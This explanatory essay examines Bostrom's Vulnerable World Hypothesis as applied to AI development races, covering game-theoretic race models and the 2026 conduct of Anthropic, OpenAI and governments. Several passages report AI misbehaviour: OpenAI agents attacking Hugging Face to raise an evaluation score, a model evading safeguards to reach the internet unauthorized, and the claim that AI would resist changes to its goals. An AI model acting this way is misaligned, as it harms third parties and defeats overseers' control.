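The historical cases do not support Bostrom's argument about short warnings. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction twelve years before Hiroshima, and chemists saw the threat from CFCs eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In both cases experts had years of notice, although few people believed them at first. Bostrom's argument is strongest for technologies that need no large industry, where little time might pass between a discovery and its use. His hypothesis leaves open whether any such technology exists, so the argument from timing can't show that one does.

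### Where control came in time

The successes shared features that a black ball might lack. CFCs did their damage over decades, so an agreement reached after thirteen years still came in time. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, and scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. No country needed CFCs to survive. Global warming also involves billions of people, but fossil fuels are much harder to replace, which suggests that the price of the alternative matters more than the number of people involved.

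Breit's censorship worked because a few editors could control what American physicists published and because the fall of France had changed many minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

The Baruch Plan failed, and so did Soviet compliance with the biological weapons treaty. In both cases, each superpower thought its rival could gain a great military advantage by cheating, and neither could reliably check. This fits Bostrom's doubts about cooperation where vital security interests are at stake. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial exception, because both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

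Preparation also helped. Governments had adopted a general treaty on the ozone layer, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before the Antarctic ozone hole was reported. It required no cuts, but it committed them to cooperate and gave them a framework for negotiating further agreements. They then needed only 28 months to agree on limits. This supports Bostrom's advice to build ways of settling international disputes while times are calm. But the Vienna Convention was a modest treaty about one known problem, whereas Bostrom wants a general ability to impose solutions to problems that nobody has yet identified.

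## Theory and a formal model of AI as a coordination problem

Artificial intelligence has a small part in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Most of its examples come from nuclear physics, biology and the climate, and Bostrom never discusses how to make an AI system do what its makers want. But he sorts dangers by who can do harm and what incentives they have, and in a footnote he applies this to AI. On that view, AI could devastate civilization because its developers fail to coordinate, even if they all understand the danger.

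### Where AI appears in the article

In his discussion of global governance, Bostrom names biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom), swarms of killer drones and AI as technologies that might give states a strong reason to strike first, as in the safe first strike scenario. He does not explain how AI would do this. AI would also analyze the recordings in the surveillance system he imagines as a remedy.

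The footnote is in Bostrom's discussion of the first nuclear test, in which fear of a German bomb might have led American scientists to accept a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. He says that a race to build machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be a real-world Type-2a vulnerability of this kind. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a developer willing to take greater risks.

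In another footnote, Bostrom describes a danger from AI that works as intended. He imagines political leaders who would kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually backfire, because people would revolt and the economy would collapse. AI police and robot workers could remove both restraints, and several such regimes could together kill enough people to reach the threshold for devastation. Bostrom counts this as a special case of Type-2a. He expects the same technology to weaken the motive, since a ruler with AI police could stay in power without mass killing, and automation would make it cheap to support everyone.

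### What the 2014 book had already said

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is mainly about the control problem, the question of how people could keep control of a machine far more intelligent than they are. He argued that an AI with almost any final goal would have reason to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to that goal. Much of the book examines ways to confine such a machine or give it suitable motives. A project would face the control problem even if it had no rivals.

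In a later chapter on competition, Bostrom described teams that each neglect safety to go faster, and he presented results from a race model he had built with two colleagues. He recommended collaboration, partly because it would reduce haste and allow more investment in safety. The idea that a race could make AI dangerous was therefore in the book five years before the article.

The book emphasizes a technical problem that competition makes worse, while the article treats the lack of coordination as the underlying problem and AI as one of several technologies that could turn it into a catastrophe.

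In the book, a project with a large enough lead might become powerful enough to form a singleton, or unified world order, whereas in the article, an institution strong enough to count as one could prevent the race. Bostrom concedes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower could in theory supply the missing global governance. A government could therefore argue that winning the AI race would stabilize the world, but if its rival argued the same, both would race harder.

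### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

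A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, where e is its enmity toward the leader. It can instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is worth almost s − d. Overtaking is better for the follower if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently if s is greater than d/e. The leader would lose the race if it chose a safety level above d/e, so it chooses min(1, d/e), which is complete safety when its lead is at least as large as the follower's enmity.

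With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower's payoff would be 0.3 for accepting defeat and almost 0.4 for overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.4, the follower's payoff is 0.2 either way, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The follower's own safety level settles at 0.2. It never builds an AI, but the leader can't be more careful without being overtaken.

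Both teams would gain from an agreement to take full precautions, which would give the leader 1 and the follower 0.5 instead of the 0.4 and 0.2 they get in the race. But if the leader kept to the agreement, the follower could cut its safety to just below 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8. This is the kind of coordination problem Bostrom has in mind.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity affects the leader's level of safety. A leader with no ill will would still cut its precautions to 0.4, since otherwise an even less careful team would win. Bostrom describes this choice in his footnote.

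The result depends heavily on how close the race is. With a lead of 0.5, the leader in this example would be completely safe. In a dead heat, safety would fall to zero no matter how mild the enmity, because each team could win by being slightly less careful than the other. This extreme result probably reflects the model's simplifications more than the real dynamics of AI development, since a tiny cut in precautions would rarely decide a real race.

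### Enmity, numbers and information

With more than two teams, the same formula holds if d is the leader's advantage over the second-ranked team. Teams further behind would have to take even greater risks to win, so they have less reason to try.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and an upper limit, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. They compare three cases, in which teams know no one's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster for some illustrative values, calculated from their formulas.

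| Upper limit of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams | No capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in all these cases. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-ranked team, and that lead tends to shrink as more teams join. When μ = 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

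Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and the strongest of five teams is seldom weak. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

Information raises the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by gambling, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind is under pressure to be less careful. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much they dislike each other. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of danger, which comes from true information, an information hazard. The result is awkward for arms control, because inspections reveal what each side can do.

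The result is hard to apply to AI today because the safest condition requires teams to be ignorant of their own capabilities, and developers now compare their models on public benchmarks. Armstrong and colleagues thought this condition was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work.

Information about a rival's progress can also reduce competition. In the model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states compete less if they learn that they are far apart and harder if they learn that they are close. The race is usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The model by Armstrong and colleagues probably exaggerates how hard closely matched rivals would compete, because in it the smallest advantage guarantees victory.

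The trade-off between safety and speed is also open to question. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that teams may need some safety for their systems to work at all. A system that ignores its users' instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. The need for a working product would limit how far safety could fall, but teams would still be tempted to skip precautions that protect the public without benefiting customers.

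### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out that teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model decide only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, anywhere between a complete pause and a full race. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

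In this model, greater danger can make the firms more careful. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is moderate, the firms may either race or hold back together, and if it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. This lends some support to the optimistic argument that governments would have controlled nuclear weapons better if the risk had been greater. Bostrom thought that argument shaky, and his doubt remains because the model assumes that both firms know how great the danger is.

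At low levels of danger, the firms may not want an agreement. Suppose two equal firms' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both race, but by only 10 percent if both slow to the pace at which safety advances, which is half as fast. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster below 10 percent a year, both firms do better by racing. They count only their own profits, and everyone else bears the risk without having agreed to it. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms counted any of society's losses.

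Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, the opposite of its effect in the older model. If firms can hide new capabilities for a time, one that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Teams in the older model choose only once, so they can use information about each other to decide whether to gamble but not to detect cheating and react to it. AI development takes years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react seems closer to reality, and the older model is weak support for secrecy.

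### Prisoner's dilemma or lack of trust

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit Armstrong and colleagues with the first formal model of a race to the bottom on AI safety. In their own model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They allow a state's loss from a catastrophe to exceed its gain from victory.

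In a simplified version, two equally capable states are equally likely to win if they make the same choice, and a state that races alone always wins. Victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and a catastrophe −5. The entries give the first state's expected payoff.

| First state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| Race | 0.10 | −0.325 |

A state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. A state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 52 percent chance that its rival will pause too. This resembles the safe first strike scenario.

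If the loss from a catastrophe were only 1, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. Roussel and colleagues report that some scholars think the AI race is a problem of trust instead. If those scholars are right, an agreement needs only to give each state good evidence that the other has stopped, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would also require a penalty for cheating.

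Roussel and colleagues' model is more similar to the older one than it looks. Armstrong and colleagues also allow a disaster to be far worse than defeat, because they measure enmity as the gap between victory and defeat divided by the gap between victory and disaster. A team that values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −9 has an enmity of only 0.1. Much of the new result comes from giving states just two options. A state can no longer win a close race with a tiny cut in safety, so cheating always means accepting the full 15 percent risk.

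Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as a very bad outcome, which would make a stable pause more likely. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

Competing developers might take too much risk because they want to win or because the danger falls partly on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two causes. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes later systems less dangerous.

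In the main example, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint interests, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk if it is removed first, but less if the shared danger is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. If the race has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the contest accounts for 44 percent.

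These numbers are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose how strongly companies respond to the contest so that the model would reproduce the assumed racing speed. The model can't do this if the period is shorter than about 13 months. The exercise does show that, under assumptions like these, a company's wish to be first can matter more than its indifference to the harm it does to others.

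In Gan's model, one company's decision to slow down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. This agrees with Bostrom's warning that calls for voluntary caution may fail when a risk-taker gains profit or prestige while the whole world bears the risk.

Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published every discovery immediately. No company could then pull ahead, because its rivals would get whatever it discovered. This is why a tie slows the companies in Gan's model, while in the model by Armstrong and colleagues it is the most dangerous situation. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign competitors.

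Other models change who bears the harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster but risk a setback that affects only themselves, so they have a self-interested reason to be careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), ruin affects both competitors, and they always deploy too early because even a competitor that fully accounts for the harm to itself ignores the equal harm to its rival.

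All these models assume a valuable prize and a danger that racing increases. They can't show that the AI race fits these assumptions, but they show which facts would matter, such as how closely matched the rivals are and whether they can see each other's progress.

### Technical error or failed coordination

Bostrom's typology suggests classifying a disaster caused by an AI system by whether well-coordinated developers would still have deployed the system. If they would have, because they wrongly believed it was safe, the cause was a technical error and the case is Type-0. If they would have waited, the cause was failed coordination and the case is Type-2a.

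In the race between two teams, the entire 60 percent risk comes from failed coordination, because both teams could have chosen complete safety. Real developers may also face dangers they don't know about. Suppose even a system built with every known precaution has a hidden flaw that causes a disaster 10 percent of the time. The leader's AI then avoids disaster 36 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.9), so the risk is 64 percent. Coordinated developers would still face the 10 percent risk, so the race adds 54 percentage points.

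The test is harder to apply to a single accident, because developers can miss a flaw by rushing. If they had trusted each other to wait, they might have used the time to find it. In Bostrom's version of the first nuclear test, another ten years of study would have settled whether the atmosphere could ignite. If "adequately coordinated" developers would always study a danger for that long, very few errors are purely technical. It seems clearer to ask first what the developers would have done with the knowledge they had, and then whether the race was the reason they didn't know more.

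The answer also depends on who does the coordinating. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms might agree to race because the danger to their profits is small, while the public would want them to stop. Gan's common rule likewise serves the companies' joint interests and ignores losses to everyone else. The test would wrongly clear an industry that coordinated perfectly in a way that harmed the public, unless it also includes whether the people who bear the risk would have agreed.

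Some disasters might result from neither error nor failed coordination. Suppose everyone on Earth agreed to accept a 1 percent risk of disaster in exchange for great medical benefits, and the disaster happened. If the risk estimate was right, nobody made a mistake or raced against anyone else. It is unclear whether this case is Type-0, because the actors were unlucky but did not misjudge the risks and benefits.

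If someone misused an AI system to make a pathogen, the vulnerability would be Type-1. Rivalry between developers could still be part of the cause if the system's developer had skipped safeguards to release it sooner.

### The article's influence on thinking about AI risk

Nielsen uses the article to rethink AI risk. The alignment problem usually means making an AI system's goals match those of its makers or of humanity. Nielsen suggests that a more powerful version would align liberal values and institutions, including the market, with differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. He reasons that safety is partly a public good, so markets supply too little of it. He thinks solving this larger alignment problem would lead to safe superintelligence and safe biotechnology.

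This definition makes the problem much harder, since it includes much of politics and economics. It also leaves open the engineering question of how to build a safe system. Nielsen does not think the hypothesis is mainly about AI, and he calls it a mistake to approach it primarily through superintelligence.

Nielsen also observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to found what became the leading AI companies. If he is right, the people who publicized the danger helped start the race. Szilard faced a similar difficulty with nuclear physics.

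Researchers who build formal models of AI races mostly draw on work other than Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Gan cites Armstrong and colleagues and economists' studies of patent races, which go back to the 1970s. Fudenberg and Koh's survey of writing on AI races includes works by Allan Dafoe (2018), Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), and Amanda Askell and colleagues (2019), but not Bostrom's article. Those works all appeared before Bostrom's article came out in a journal in November 2019.

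*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) presents AI governance as a coordination failure. It relies on Bostrom's 2014 book for the claim that unsafe AI would threaten everyone, including the winner of the AI race, and cites Askell and colleagues for the view that AI's current path is collectively harmful.

These lines of influence are hard to separate because many of the people involved knew each other. Bostrom's working paper was already circulating, and in the published article he thanks Armstrong, Shulman and Dafoe for comments, along with Miles Brundage, one of Askell's co-authors. Ideas may have passed in either direction without being cited.

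Similar arguments can also arise independently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares the AI race to the nuclear arms race and attributes risk to competitive pressure as well as to the nature of the technology. This is close to Bostrom's view, but by 2023 the idea was available in several places.

The closest parallel to the whole hypothesis may be a report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They argue that economic and strategic pressure will probably bring society to a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, and they want governance and technical safeguards that contain the danger indefinitely.

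This is much like the permanent stabilization that Bostrom thinks a permanent vulnerability would require, but in Stix and colleagues' account, a malfunction can start the catastrophe even if nobody wants to do harm and developers have solved the alignment problem. The resemblance doesn't show that they borrowed the idea from Bostrom.

The article's contribution to thinking about AI therefore seems modest. It placed AI in a general theory of dangerous technology, alongside nuclear weapons and pathogens, and offered a way to distinguish accidents from coordination failures. The idea of a race to the bottom on AI safety came from earlier work, some of it Bostrom's.

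### Whether coordination matters only because alignment is hard

Some people might object that focusing on coordination treats only a symptom. They might say that a race to build better calculators would be harmless, and that rivalry over AI is dangerous only because safe AI is hard to build or because dangerous uses are easy. On this view, researchers should work on those problems directly.

The objection is partly right. If precautions did not slow a team down, every team in the race model would take them. Gan's model also partly supports the objection, because delay reduces risk there mainly by giving safety research time to build up knowledge. An agreement to slow down would therefore do little good if nobody used the time for that research. If developers learned nothing from safety research, a slower pace could even increase the danger by leaving risky systems in use for longer.

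But in the race model the technical problem is already solved. Both teams can choose complete safety from the start, and the chance of disaster is still 60 percent because safety slows them down. Suppose that complete safety reduced a team's capability by only k units instead of one. By the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety would be min(1, d/(ke)). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the race would be completely safe once k fell to 0.4.

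The formula also gives a rough way to compare the two kinds of work. Halving either the cost of safety or the follower's enmity raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, so the better investment depends on which is easier to reduce.

Technical progress on safety may itself need coordination. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build AI with general human-level abilities would undermine the prospects for effective safety research. If so, the technical safety problem gets harder as the race speeds up.

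Coordination would matter for misuse too. If ten developers had systems that could help make a pathogen, nine careful developers could not make up for a careless tenth. Better technical safeguards would help only if every developer used them.

Perfect alignment wouldn't remove every danger, either. Bostrom's AI police force does exactly what the ruler wants, and an AI system that found an enemy's missile submarines would do exactly what its navy wanted. Even if a defender of the objection calls these cases misuse, governments are the ones misusing the technology, and Bostrom wants global governance because domestic policing can't restrain them.

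How much the winner would gain is also in dispute. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner would necessarily gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the race model, a team that expected to do fairly well after losing would have lower enmity, and the leader could then be more careful. If winning is worth less than the rivals think, showing them this would make the race safer without a treaty or a technical breakthrough.

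## Observed conduct of AI developers and governments

Formal models of an AI race assume that developers want to win and that precautions slow them down. The conduct of developers and governments can test those assumptions. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop work if it couldn't make its systems safe enough. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training of their strongest models, and the US president refused to slow developers down.

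### What would count as evidence

If AI is a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful developers have incentives to risk devastation, mainly because each fears that another will overtake it. The clearest evidence for this would be a developer dropping a precaution it considers worthwhile because a rival might otherwise take the lead. The clearest evidence against it would be a developer accepting a real loss to take a precaution alone, without knowing whether its rivals will do the same.

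Restraint is harder to interpret than recklessness, because a company can be careful for reasons other than concern for the public. A company whose AI has broken out of a test environment would repair its security even if it had no such concern. A leading company's caution is also consistent with the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

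Comparing what a company does on its own with what it thinks every company should do can help show the effects of rivalry. Rivalry should make the two differ, but they can also differ for other reasons, such as when nobody yet knows how to take a precaution.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the rules with a version without this promise.

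The stated reason in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is nearly the same choice that Bostrom describes in his footnote on superintelligence.

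Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, pressure from a reckless rival, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected such a rival to appear, much as a government in the safe first strike scenario may attack because of what it thinks the other side will do.

In its new policy, Anthropic sets out its own plans alongside recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its plans fall further short of the recommendations as the danger increases. For AI that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard on its own. For AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or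 steal a model to cause catastrophe. Its own plans at that level are security research, central records of its AI development, systematic tests and published risk reports, and it does not guarantee how safe the result would be.

An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay its work. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match its highly capable model, it would delay until it could argue convincingly that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models could make that argument, it would delay until its own safeguards were as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race model predicts the most danger. The July 2026 version still included an appendix on competitors.

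Anthropic says it would hold back if it were sure that its rivals had, which suggests that the race is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But this condition is hard to meet, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and nobody has tested whether Anthropic would keep its word.

### Reasons other than rivalry

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons for the change. The first is that its danger thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results come in. The second is a political climate that favors competitiveness and growth over regulation.

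Some safeguards may also be impossible for now. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Better trust between rivals would not remove that obstacle, although more time might.

Anthropic's old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later broadened it to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Its restraint was therefore conditional on its rivals from the start, and the 2026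 version mostly reverses the default. Anthropic now begins from looser safeguards and will raise them if others are strict or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it began from strict safeguards and could lower them if others were lax.

Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They add that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly safeguard or a halt. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

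The change did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic had introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, and it says it did so alone and at a reasonable cost. That counts against the race model's extreme result, in which a very close race reduces safety to almost nothing.

### Whether competition can improve safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes how this works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

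OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so. But a written policy is easy to adopt, and the spread of policies with escape clauses doesn't show that any developer would accept a large loss for the sake of safety. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that the company has the most influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

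The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race toward superintelligence as well as into better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. If he is right, a company can sincerely compete on safety and still leave the world in more danger than if it had never existed.

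### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI has paused or delayed model training more than once. In July 2026 its agents attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

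These decisions set OpenAI back while its rivals were free to carry on. They show that a leading company will sometimes give up speed, which a simple model of an AI race would not predict. But each decision followed trouble with OpenAI's own systems. An AI that ignores its limits is a liability to its maker, and after a public break-in a company also has to consider lawsuits, customers and regulators.

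Suppose a company that cared only about winning would pause after such an incident 70 percent of the time, and a company that cared about public safety would pause 95 percent of the time. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of company equally likely should, after seeing a pause, put the probability that the company cares about public safety at only 58 percent. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would make such pauses weak evidence about motives.

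The incidents at OpenAI are also weak evidence because they threatened OpenAI itself, whereas a Type-2a danger is one that a developer imposes on other people. A model that was safe for its maker and profitable to sell but dangerous to everyone else would be a harder test.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training (the long and expensive first stage of building a model) for its next leading model from November until at least January. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable.

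Anthropic's slowdown is the best example so far of a company slowing down on its own, without an accident prompting it. It came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so the company has been more cautious in practice than its written commitments require.

The sacrifice was limited, however. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which by Amodei's own account will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic was also at the front of the field, where caution costs least. Its share price rose 16 percent that day, eleven days after it had listed on the stock market, so investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss. (A broker had recommended the shares the same day, and the company joined a major stock index, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise.)

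Anthropic wants a longer delay from everyone than it has adopted alone. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while his company's voluntary one is 14. In his September essay he said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. Part of the difference may be prudence, because Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and says it will extend the delay if its security isn't ready by January, but rivalry would also produce a gap of this kind.

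### Calls to slow down together

Many people in the AI industry describe their situation as a coordination problem. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the tools to slow it deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

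The letter's signatories did not ask for a pause, and signing required nothing of their employers. One signatory commented that the plan would work only if it were international and that doing it badly could make matters worse. The letter is good evidence that insiders feel the pressure Bostrom describes, but it shows little about what any company would give up to relieve it.

By August, development at the leading companies seemed to have slowed. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, so no driver loses position by slowing. He noted that the comparison was flawed because AI companies had no formal agreement.

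Amodei tried to supply something like a rule in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the July break-in was a warning to every company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed a plan in three steps:

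1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to outside evaluators, the one step that doesn't depend on anyone else, as one would expect in a coordination problem. But rivals responded quickly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, and that OpenAI soon matched the promise on evaluators. If companies copy each other's restraint this readily, a small first move may achieve more than the race model implies, because teams in that model choose only once.

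The companies copied modest measures, which have proved harder to carry out than to announce. Thezvi says that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that outside tests will matter unless a bad result has consequences.

Antitrust law is another obstacle to a joint slowdown, because competitors who agree to one may be forming an illegal cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

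This makes the American companies an imperfect test of Bostrom's argument about global governance. The leading ones are subject to one government, which could impose the same limits on all of them or let them make an agreement. If they fail to coordinate, the cause is partly that government's choice and only partly the lack of a world authority, which matters more for rivalry between the United States and China.

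### Whether coordination would be enough

A few hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for one level of capability before moving to the next. The Chinese version of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that OpenAI wants to measure capability by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Rivals would therefore struggle to tell whether anyone had broken the limit.

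Fear of rivals is not the only reason for the haste. Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason concerns competition. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and suspects that he would not.

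The classification of AI danger depends partly on whether developers would press ahead even with perfect coordination. If they would because they judged the benefits worth the risk, and they were wrong, the situation would be Type-0. An agreement among them would slow the work but might not prevent the disaster.

### Motives and self-interest

Almost everything known about these companies' motives comes from the companies themselves, and "our rivals would not stop" is a convenient explanation for a profitable choice. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much fear of careless competitors influenced the company in February, compared with the wish to keep selling new models.

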